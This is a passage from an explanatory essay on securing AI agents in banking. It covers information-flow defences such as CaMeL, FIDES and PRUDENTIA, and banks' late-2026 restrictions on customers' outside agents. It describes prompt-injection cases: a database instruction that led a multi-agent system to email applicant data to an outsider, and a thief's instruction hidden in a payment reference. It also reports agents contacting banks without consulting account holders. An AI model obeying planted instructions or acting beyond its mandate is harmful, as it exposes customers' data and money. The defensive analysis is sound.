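Microsoft's next system, PRUDENTIA, tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that the model can choose steps the engine will allow. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues tested it in AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES, but needed about half as many approvals.

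PRUDENTIA can also have a person endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an email that lists ten errands, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The invented bank would gain little, because each invoice leads to one payment. Endorsement would also be risky there, because a clerk who endorsed the invoice reader's output without checking it against another source would cause the system to trust any false account number in it.

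Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. They built a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

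Multi-CaMeL passes instructions and data in separate fields, and its interpreter keeps tool results out of the instruction field. Across 949 attack cases run on each of five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. In the test with 112 tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

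Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The test uses a fixed set of attacks, so it can't show how much protection CaMeL adds for the strongest models against an attacker who adapts. CaMeL's restrictions apply whether or not the model recognises the attack.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system in which a model that reads untrusted data can keep using tools, but its privileges drop to those of the data's source. An agent that had read Harrow's invoice could do only what Harrow may do, such as request payment. Both this system and CaMeL resisted every attack in one set of 105.

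The amount of useful work lost to labels also depends on how a bank divides work among its agents and tools. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that certain features of this arrangement correlate strongly with the loss, with a coefficient of up to 0.96. Systems with denser connections lost less. A bank may therefore be able to use a system's design to estimate the loss before building it.

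Labels can also miss influence that doesn't involve copied text. An agent might read in an invoice that Harrow has changed banks, save this as a note in its own words and act on it a week later. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, a tool that traces influence through meaning and memory. In a test of 400 scenarios, it found such connections more reliably than FIDES. It analyses records afterwards, so it could help the bank investigate a bad payment but not block one.

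### What the limits assume

Every limit depends on something that the bank has to get right or trust.

| Limit | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | The software that isolates the tool has no flaw through which the tool can escape |
| Filtering proxy | All traffic passes through it, and the permitted addresses don't misuse what they receive |
| Separate zones | The host controls everything that moves between them |
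| Checks on inputs and outputs | The bank can define a valid value in advance |
| Information-flow control | The labels, policies and exceptions are correct, and the interpreter and policy engine enforce them |

Kolluri and colleagues state that CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA all assume that the tools are trustworthy and that the attacker controls only some of the outside data. They explicitly exclude tool poisoning. The assumption that tools are trustworthy matters most to a bank worried about tool authors. If the registry lookup's description contained a false rule about payments, the privileged model would treat it as trusted text and could write it into the program. To prevent this, the bank would have to write the descriptions itself, or generate them from the code as TRUSTDESC does.

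The policy engine also can't monitor what a tool's code does while it runs, so the bank still needs the sandbox. *APPA* (2026) fits the bank's situation better because it treats responses from unvetted third-party tools as untrusted, but it doesn't cover malformed tools or leaks through timing.

FIDES leaves covert channels open too. It tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but an observer can also learn from which calls the agent makes. If the invented agent looked up only suppliers with invoices above $10,000, the lookup tool's author would learn from each query that such an invoice had arrived.

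The sandbox and the policy engine are trusted in the technical sense, like Lampson's operating system, and outsiders may have written them too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because features such as a program's ability to inspect and change itself make it hard to prove where data can go. It recommends a smaller language designed for security. With these systems, the bank relies less on many tool authors and more on the few who write isolation software. This is usually a good trade, because many more people examine a widely used operating system than a volunteer's invoice reader.

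### When the author runs the server

The bank can't sandbox the registry lookup, because the lookup runs on its author's machine. The bank can only choose what to send to it and what to accept in return.

The bank could send fewer queries to the lookup. At 400 invoices a day, the agent makes about 8,000 queries in a month of 20 working days. If the bank has 1,000 suppliers, it could instead check each one once a month, in alphabetical order, so that the queries would no longer reveal when invoices arrive. This follows Lampson's advice that the customer should control what goes into a channel. But the lookup's author would still learn every supplier's name, and the bank might not notice for a month that a company had dissolved.

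The Coalition for Secure AI recommends attestation for remote servers where possible, using protected hardware that also prevents the machine's operator from reading the server's memory. In principle, this could confine a program on someone else's machine. Even if the lookup's author agreed to set it up, the bank would still need to know that the attested code doesn't send queries elsewhere. The coalition adds that the hardware doesn't fix vulnerabilities in the code or stop some sophisticated physical attacks.

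A server with many customers can also leak data between them. The coalition cites a flaw in AI features from Asana, a work-management software company, that mixed data between organisations in May 2025 and affected up to 1,000 of them. The coalition advises using a server run by the provider of the underlying service instead of a third party's. The invented bank would therefore use the official company registry's own server, if the registry has one.

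The bank has even less room to limit the screening service, which must receive each supplier's name to check it. The host can reduce the service's answer to "clear" or "match", but it can't check whether the answer is right.

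## When the customer chooses the agent

The invented bank chose its invoice reader, registry lookup and screening service, and it can drop any of them. A bank has much less say when a customer brings an outside agent. Meta launched such an agent, a personal assistant called Muse, in September 2026, and some people have given assistants like it their bank passwords. The bank did not choose or vet the agent's author and may have no contract with that author. It also doesn't run the host, so it can't inspect the agent's instructions, filter what the agent reads or ask a clerk to approve a call. The bank can only limit what its own systems will do for the agent. This makes outside agents a hard case for the argument that safety rests on trust in authors.

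### What the banks did in October and November 2026

JPMorgan Chase refused to admit outside agents, the first of several restrictions. Jamie Dimon explained the refusal to analysts on 13 October. Many banks still permit open banking, in which a customer lets an approved provider, such as the data-sharing company Plaid, fetch account data.

| Institution | Outside agents in customers' accounts | Read-only access or controlled connection |
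|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them | Allows read-only access through providers such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Blocks logins and transactions | Allows limited read-only access through certain providers |
| Bank of America | Limits their access to deposits | Is working with agents' makers so that a person approves money leaving an account |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks them | Is building a read-only connection |
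| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's own risk | Allows read-only data sharing |
| Morgan Stanley | Reportedly blocks them | Planned in June to let corporate clients' agents retrieve information from its stock-plan platforms |

Most of these policies are on the record. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) draws on public statements by JPMorgan Chase, Schwab and Citigroup and on Wells Fargo's published terms. Bank of America described its limits in a CNBC interview on 14 October, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The American Bazaar reported Morgan Stanley's plan for corporate clients, but the claim that the bank blocks other agents comes from unnamed sources. The bank's spokesperson said only that it had not observed rogue agents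 on its platforms.

The evidence about what agents did inside accounts is weaker. On 22 October Axios reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without a customer's instructions. Two people confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents, but IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the claims about agents exceeding their instructions came from Axios. Madison Mills, an Axios reporter, told CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that the agents were mostly following users' instructions and were not hacking or emptying accounts. In one type of case, an agent called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* adds that no confirmed report shows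 a customer losing money through the activity Axios and Reuters described.

### The banks' reasons

Banks say they struggle to distinguish agents from customers. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record. According to Mother Jones, a senior bank official told Axios that it was also hard to distinguish an agent the customer had authorised from one that had gone rogue.

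Yet a banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block these logins. Both accounts can be true, because a bank may detect software by its network address or click speed, but it can count only the agents it recognises. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocked attempts by major agents 10 to 20 times a week. Wurster thinks the number is low because few people use agents this way, according to Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*. The number could also be low because Schwab misses some attempts.

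The banks' second concern is control. A customer might ask an agent only to review their spending, but the agent might move money because it misunderstood the request or followed someone else's instructions. A thief could send the customer one dollar with an instruction in the payment reference, which the agent would read along with the other transactions. If the agent then made a transfer, the bank would see a valid login and a correctly completed form.

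Banks also don't know who would have to pay for a transfer that the customer never intended. Bank of America says it will keep its limits until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. Others have used their contracts to put the loss on the customer. Under Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, an agent's transactions count as the customer's own, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that customers must withdraw an agent's authority in time and keep proof that they did so, and that they remain liable until the bank has been told. Wells Fargo says this is because customers can grant and withdraw this authority outside its systems, where it can't always see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer did everything right and the agent carried on anyway.

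TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citigroup's new terms make customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, but that the terms don't apply to the bank's own AI tools. PNC's terms, which take effect on 19 December, bar outside agents from starting payments unless the bank expressly agrees, according to Webnews' *Le banche ora lanciano l'allarme per l'utilizzo dell'AI sui conti correnti*.

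Terms that shift liability move the risk from the bank to the customer without making anyone less dependent on the agent's author. The customer usually can't inspect the agent's code or negotiate with Meta.

The terms may not hold up in every dispute. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that banks' warnings do not automatically override federal consumer law. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits what a consumer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. The limit doesn't apply if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made the transfer, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. The official commentary gives a family member and a co-worker as examples of such a person. It is unclear whether an AI agent or its maker counts as one. Because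 the rule requires only notice to the bank, a customer who gave notice but kept no proof that the agent's access had ended might still have a good case against Wells Fargo.

### The case for letting agents in

FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) describes agents that could help households manage their daily finances and build long-term security. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, argued that sharing a password with an agent may break a bank's terms but is in no way a cyberattack. He wants banks to support such agents, with read-only access as an interim step. According to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he cited American Express as an example of a better connection, which Muse's users can set up, limit and cut off.

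US law has not settled what customers can demand. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share account data, free, with third parties that a customer authorises. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court blocked enforcement. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The bureau is now reconsidering the rule, including who may represent a consumer and whether banks may charge. Even the original rule would not have given customers a general right to have an agent move their money, because it was about access to data.

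Banks had a similar dispute with budgeting apps in 2019. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* describes Cushion, a start-up whose chatbot logged in to customers' accounts and disputed bank fees. Cushion had won almost $1 million in refunds in just over a year. One large bank threatened to block it and urged it to use an approved intermediary, but Cushion's founder feared that the intermediary's connection wouldn't let the chatbot contest fees. A connection that the bank designs can be safer for customers and still exclude a service that costs the bank money.

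Agents could now cost banks far more than disputed fees do, by finding customers better interest rates. A customer with $10,000 in a checking account earns $10 a year at the US average rate of 0.1%, but would earn $330 at the 3.3% an agent could find elsewhere. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. This is a worst case, since customers need some of that money at hand for daily payments, but even a tenth of that cost would be nearly $5 billion a year.

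This interest doesn't make the security concerns false. Blocking transfers protects customers from theft and also keeps deposits in the bank, so we can't tell from the current restrictions which motive matters more. An agent that could prove its identity and move cash only to the customer's own savings account at another bank would pose little risk of theft, so a bank that still refused it would probably be protecting its deposits. JPMorgan Chase evidently doesn't object to automatic transfers when it controls the software. It is building a tool called Smart Cash to sweep customers' money automatically, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

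### A password and a read-only connection

Suppose the owner of Harrow Paper has $30,000 in a personal account at the invented bank, and gives Muse the password so it can work out how much the owner spends on restaurants. Muse needs only a list of transactions for this. But the bank's website lets anyone who logs in as the owner add a payee and transfer money, so the password gives Muse all of the owner's authority, which violates least privilege. The owner may have told Muse only to read the transactions, but the bank doesn't know about that instruction and can't enforce it.

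With a read-only connection, the owner logs in on the bank's own site and approves a request for data. The bank then issues a token, a separate credential that works only for reading balances and transactions. The bank's server refuses any transfer requested with the token, even if the agent's author is hostile. The bank can also cancel the token without changing the owner's password, and can see in its logs which requests came through the connection.

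Schwab plans to build its read-only connection with MCP, but MCP doesn't make a connection read-only, because a server can offer a tool that transfers money as easily as one that reports a balance. The restriction would come from the permissions Schwab applies, as IBTimes UK explains. Schwab could leave out any tool that moves money, and have its account systems reject transfers made with the connection's credential in case someone later added such a tool by mistake. Labelling a tool "read-only" would neither remove it nor block its transfers. Schwab writes the tools, but an outsider supplies the model and the host, so Schwab can't count on the host to ask the customer before a risky call.

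According to Mother Jones, Muse gets financial data through intermediaries such as Plaid, and customers either give Plaid their password or approve its access through the bank's portal. If Plaid holds the password, it has all of the customer's authority, even if it passes only data to Muse. The bank then has to rely on Plaid to keep Muse limited to data.

Muse also deals with other websites, so the payment reference planted by the thief might get it to disclose the owner's transactions even if its access is read-only. Read-only access would still prevent it from transferring money through the connection.

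An agent that pays the owner's bills needs more authority. National Law Review suggests that banks consider offering a connection with permissions and limits for each agent. The bank in the example could allow payments of up to $500 a day, only to payees the owner has approved through the bank. A hostile agent could still overpay the electricity company by a few hundred dollars, but it couldn't send the $30,000 to a stranger. The bank could set these limits without trusting Muse's author. This supports the argument's weaker conclusion, that the trust a bank needs depends on the limits it sets.

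### Singapore's "Know Your Agent" plan

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, wants banks to know more about the agents themselves. On 19 November 2026 its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced plans for a common "Know Your Agent" protocol, a standard way for customers' agents and financial institutions to exchange information. According to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, a bank would learn:

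- who the agent is and whom it represents;
- what authority it has;
- what mandate it operates under;
- its origins and reliability.

The bank would then decide what the agent may do and provide a dedicated secure channel for it. Chia said that agents with more discretion and more impact need stronger controls, and advised people not to give personal agents their login details in the meantime. Singapore's three local banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, have raised similar concerns and do not yet admit outside agents, according to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*

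The plan builds on a framework that MAS published in July for deciding what an agent may do, checking each action before it happens, and keeping records for later review. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that the framework is not regulatory guidance. MAS will also set up a sandbox (a supervised trial) in which agents manage companies' cash and make payments with digital money. In the cash-management trial, each company would set its agent's mandate, and the bank would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction.

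### What identifying an agent proves

Identity is the easiest part to establish. If Meta signed Muse's requests, a thief could no longer pass off another program as Muse, and the bank could block one company's agents without blocking all of them. But the signature would not show who wrote the tools and skills Muse had used, any of which might have influenced the request. If the customer ran an open-source agent on a home computer, the signature might identify only the customer.

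Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal when a personal agent is acting for a customer. A malicious agent could log in with a stolen password and not send the signal, so banks would still have to detect or block agents that use passwords.

Proof of authority shows that the customer agreed to something. Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, said people should bind agents as tightly as any power of attorney, because agents act under whatever credentials they hold (*Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, The Business Times, 2026). But a power of attorney shows only that someone may sign for a client, not that a particular signature serves the client's interests.

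A mandate is most useful when it is specific enough for the bank to enforce. The bank can check a payment against "pay the electricity company up to $200 a month". It can't check a transfer against "keep my money where it earns the most", because it doesn't know which offers the agent compared or whether one of them contained a planted instruction.

Evidence of reliability comes closest to showing how an agent behaves, but it covers only past behaviour, and the agent's maker can change the model or its tools at any time. Even when a reliability score is accurate, many payments can go wrong. If a million customers' agents each made ten payments a month and got 99.99% of them right, 1,000 payments a month would be wrong. Identification would help the bank trace those payments to a particular agent and company, but only limits on the payments would keep the losses small.

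## The tool that lies while doing its job

Residual trust is the reliance on a tool's author that remains after a bank has put every practical limit in place. Suppose the invented bank has done this, so that each outside tool has only the access its job requires, the host filters what goes in and out, and the payment tool takes account numbers from the bank's own records. An author who plants instructions, as in the A2M experiments, or tries to steal the payment credential is now unlikely to succeed. But the author can still have the tool return a false result that satisfies every rule, or misuse information that the bank has to send.

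### One name on the sanctions list

Suppose someone bribes an employee of the screening firm to make its service clear one sanctioned supplier. The service screens every other name correctly. It receives only the supplier's name, which it needs to do its job, so the bank can't prevent the attack by restricting its access further. The host accepts only "clear" or "match" from the service, but that doesn't prevent the attack either, because the employee only needs the service to return a false "clear".

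The payment limits don't help either. The supplier delivers real goods and sends an accurate invoice that matches the purchase order, and the money goes to the recorded account, so the staff who reconcile the day's payments find nothing missing. The bank has lost no money, but it has broken the law. It can claim under its contract with the firm only if it finds out.

### An exchange rate that is slightly too high

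Suppose 100 of the bank's 400 daily invoices are in euros and total $500,000. The bank adds a price feed, a tool that reports the current dollar price of a euro, and agrees to buy its euros from a currency dealer at that price. The feed's author secretly works with the dealer and reports a price 0.5% too high. The bank overpays by $2,500 a day, or $625,000 over a year of 250 working days.

The feed needs no access to the bank's systems, since it only supplies a number. The host could reject any price more than 2% from the previous day's, but a much tighter rule would also reject correct prices, because exchange rates can move by 0.5% in a day. The overpayment on an average invoice is only $25. The arithmetic also looks right to anyone who checks it using the feed's own price.

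### A record of the bank's queries

The registry lookup returns correct answers, but its author records which companies the bank asks about and sells the list to fraudsters, who use it to send convincing fake invoices. The host can limit what the author receives to company names, but the lookup can't work without those names. The bank can't solve this form of the confinement problem with a sandbox, because the lookup runs on the author's machine.

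The answers the bank receives are true, so checking them would not reveal the problem. Using a second lookup service would make the problem worse by giving another author the same list. If the official register offers all its records as a download, the bank can avoid most of the problem by searching them on its own machine. The register's operator then learns only that the bank downloaded the file.

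Otherwise, the bank can hide its suppliers among decoys. If it adds nine unrelated companies for each of its 1,000 suppliers, each name the tool's author sees has a 10% chance of being a real supplier. The bank has to use the same decoys every month, or the author could pick out the names that recur. The bank would also make 10,000 queries a month instead of 1,000, and a free service might block it.

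### Two banks that missed sanctioned customers

Two published enforcement cases show what a wrong screening result can lead to. In both, the cause was error, not intent.

MidFirst, an American bank, maintained accounts and processed 34 payments for two people in the 14 days after the US government sanctioned them. OFAC (2022), the US Treasury's sanctions office, blamed the bank's misunderstanding of how often its vendor screened customers. The law firm Bracewell (2022) mentions only five transactions, worth more than $610,000, and adds that MidFirst used both outsourced and internal screening. OFAC imposed no fine. According to Hunton's *OFAC to Banks*, MidFirst now rescreens all its customers whenever the sanctions list changes, and its vendor has changed how often it screens.

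In February 2023, Bank of Scotland processed 24 payments, worth £77,383.39, to or from the account of a customer under the UK's Russia sanctions. The customer had opened the account with a British passport that used a common alternative spelling of their name. BCLP's *New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence* reports that the bank's screening system did not connect the two spellings. The UK's sanctions office, OFSI, imposed a £160,000 penalty and advised other firms to learn from the case in *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026).

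The alternative spelling was in another data source, a commercial list that the bank's parent company, Lloyds Banking Group, used to screen for politically exposed persons (people whose public positions increase the risk of corruption). Comsure's *OFSI blog Bank of Scotland 160,000 sanctions breach penalty key points* dates that list's alert to 7 February, the day before the first payment. But the bank had no clear procedure for escalating a possible sanctions match, and it kept processing payments until 24 February.

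A dishonest author could imitate this error by leaving one spelling out of a screening service. The gap would look like an ordinary oversight if the bank discovered it. The two cases also provide little evidence of how often authors do this, because regulators can publish only the failures that someone has noticed.

### Asking a second supplier

The bank could send each name to two screening services and pay only if both clear it. If each service misses 2% of true matches and their misses are independent, one service would miss 200 of every 10,000 true matches, and the two together would miss four.

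If both services draw on the same faulty list, the combined miss rate stays near 2%. Even partial overlap removes most of the benefit. If half of each service's misses come from a shared list and the rest are independent, the two together miss about 1% of true matches, 25 times as many as if all their misses were independent. Before paying for a second service, the bank should ask where each one gets its names.

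Two suppliers can also make the same mistakes without sharing a list. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025), members from banks, technology firms and academia warned that if many firms use the same or similar models, even from different vendors, their errors could be correlated.

A second service also adds false alarms. If each service independently and wrongly flagged 1% of honest suppliers, the bank would have to look into about eight payments a day instead of four.

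The 0.04% figure applies only to accidental misses. Someone who has bribed an employee at one service needs only a name that the other service will miss, and can test different spellings against that service in advance. Finding one that works still takes effort, and a second, honest service makes the bribe less likely to succeed.

The bank could check the exchange-rate feed against a price that a central bank publishes once a day. Suppose accurate prices typically differ from the published one by 0.4% (the standard deviation) because they come from different times of day. The average of *n* daily differences then has a standard deviation of 0.4%/√*n*. If the bank investigates once the average is three standard deviations from zero, it needs about (3 × 0.4%/*e*)² days to find a constant error of *e*.

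An error of 0.5% would take about six days to find and would cost the bank $15,000. An error of 0.05% would take 576 working days, or more than two years, and would cost $144,000. A thief who chose the smaller error would earn less each day but almost ten times as much before the bank investigated. A second live feed is a better comparison because the bank can read both prices at the same moment. If honest live feeds typically differ by 0.02%, the bank could find the 0.05% error in two days.

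### Checking against the bank's own records

Governments publish their sanctions lists, so the bank can download them and search for each supplier's exact name. This check doesn't depend on the screening firm, and it would catch a bribed employee who had cleared a name that appears on a list. The bank would then rely on the firm only for harder matches, such as alternative spellings and companies that a sanctioned person owns under another name.

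The records have to come from somewhere other than the tool. If the screening service cleared a supplier when the bank first approved it, and the bank saved that answer, the service's later answer could match it even if both were false. The saved answer could also mislead other systems. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, at the consultancy Deloitte, describe how an agent that checks customers' identities could learn a false rule and pass its mistakes on to agents that look for money laundering.

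### What people find by rechecking

The bank's staff could also recheck a random 5% of the screening results, or 20 of the 400 each day, using a different source. If the service returns *k* false results, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^*k*.

| False results | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| One in total | 5% |
| One a day for five days | 23% |
| Ten in one day | 40% |
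| Ten a day for five days | 92% |

If a tool returns many false results, random sampling finds the problem within days, but it usually misses a single targeted false result. To have a 90% chance of catching one false result, staff would have to recheck 90% of all results, or 360 of the 400 produced each day.

These figures assume that the tool's author can't tell which results the staff will recheck, and that the staff recognise every false result they see. The second assumption is optimistic. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warns in its June 2026 draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that people may trust automated output too readily. If the staff recognised only half the false results they rechecked, the chance of catching at least one of ten false results in a day would fall from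 40% to 22%.

The draft gives an example of a financial institution that checks a sample of an agent's actions and doesn't let the agent carry out financial transactions until the institution has done further tests. The invented bank's agent already makes payments, so the bank needs to use its sample to find errors that have real consequences.

A targeted lie may also have to be repeated. If the sanctioned supplier sends an invoice every month, the service has to clear that supplier 12 times a year, and random sampling has a 46% chance of catching at least one of those results. Working through the supplier list in order would be more reliable, since staff checking 20 suppliers a day would recheck all 1,000 in 50 working days. They could still miss a supplier that the bank pays only once. To reduce that risk, the clerk who approves each new payee could also search the government's list.

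### Building every tool in-house

If the bank wrote all its tools itself, the volunteers and the screening firm could no longer change what the agent receives, and the bank would rely more on its own employees. It can check their backgrounds, require a second person to approve each change and dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. It has to rely on a supplier to do the same with the supplier's staff. But a dishonest employee may know which results the bank rechecks and how large a payment can be before anyone looks at it, which an outside author would have to guess.

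The bank's engineers would probably still use open-source packages, since writing software to read every kind of PDF is a lot of work. Suppose the new invoice reader depends on 60 packages, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a hostile change in a year. The chance of at least one such change is 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%. The volunteer's reader probably depends on similar packages, so the bank may no longer have to trust the volunteer but still have to trust the packages' authors.

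The bank also relies on the developer of its model, because the model decides which tools the agent calls. If the bank's engineers use the same model to write and review the tools, a weakness in the model could affect how the tools are written, reviewed and chosen. This is already plausible, since the FSB draft describes an insurer that used an AI tool to write six million lines of code in 2025. Members of the Bank of England consortium pointed out that firms using the same models for coding could end up with very similar programs. Two banks that each built their own reader might therefore share a flaw.

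Even if a bank writes its own program to search for a company or convert euros to dollars, it still has to trust whoever supplies the company records and exchange rates.

The bank's own tools may also make more mistakes than a vendor's. A screening firm can spread the cost of collecting alternative spellings across hundreds of customers. If the bank's own screener missed 4% of true matches and the firm's missed 2%, the bank would accept twice as many accidental misses to prevent a deliberate one that might never happen. Building in-house makes more sense when the bank already has the information the tool needs, such as the account numbers of existing suppliers.

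### One author, many banks

In the earlier example, the company that sold an invoice reader to 200 banks for $10 million a year had too much business to lose by stealing from one of them. But it could steal from all 200 at once. If each bank had the invented bank's limits, under which at most $200,000 a day can go to unknown accounts, the company could take $40 million in a day, which is four years' revenue. It would still risk prosecution, but the prospect of losing customers would deter it less.

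Each bank might consider a loss of $200,000 acceptable, but none of them is responsible for the total. Members of the Bank of England's consortium raised this kind of problem in October 2025. They said dependence on a few critical vendors could create single points of failure, and asked whether agents and the developing protocols that connect them could spread flawed updates between firms faster. The minutes record members' views, not the Bank's policy.

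American Banker linked the remark about protocols to MCP and noted in April 2026 that no US banking regulator had said anything similar. The consortium discussed MCP by name at that meeting, but mainly as a way to access more data.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, record a distinction members made between fast and slow contagion. An outage at a shared provider can disrupt many firms within minutes and everyone notices, whereas correlated errors can spread gradually and may become visible only when somebody compares firms. Members suggested that supervisors should ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe, test and contain AI systems, as well as whether each firm can use them safely.

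The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists dependence on third parties among the risks that are particularly hard to monitor, partly because authorities have little data. Many of the authorities the board surveyed ask financial firms whether they use outside AI, but only a few ask how critical it is. The board's June 2026 draft adds that providers may change the models behind their products without adequate notice, and that firms relying on common models or data may behave alike. It encourages firms to record their dependence on AI suppliers and to explore joint exercises with them.

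The board published its final guidance in October. In it, the board asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the board's warning that an agent's actions can change when the agent gains new tools.

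Both bodies focus mainly on the large companies that supply models and computing power. The consortium's survey found concentration at those two levels, with few alternatives. A volunteer's package could be just as widespread without appearing in such a survey, because firms might not think of its author as a supplier. The UK has been slow to supervise even the large companies directly. In April 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the critical third parties regime by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

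Lies can also be easier to find when many banks use the same author's tools, provided the banks share their results. Suppose the author returns one false result to each of 200 banks, and each bank rechecks 5% of its results. Each bank has a 5% chance of catching its false result, but the chance that at least one bank does so is more than 99.99%. That bank's staff then have to recognise the result as a deliberate lie, rather than correct it as a one-off mistake, and warn the other banks. Consortium members suggested standard reports of AI incidents so that firms could learn from each other's failures. Such reports would help less against a lie told to just one bank, such as the one about the sanctioned supplier.

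The banks could also install updates at different times. If 20 of the 200 installed each new version a week before the rest and reconciled their payments daily, an attack that began immediately could take $4 million from those 20 on the first day, instead of $40 million from all 200. The other 180 would have time to reject the update. An author who expected this could set the attack to begin a month later, when all 200 were running the new version.
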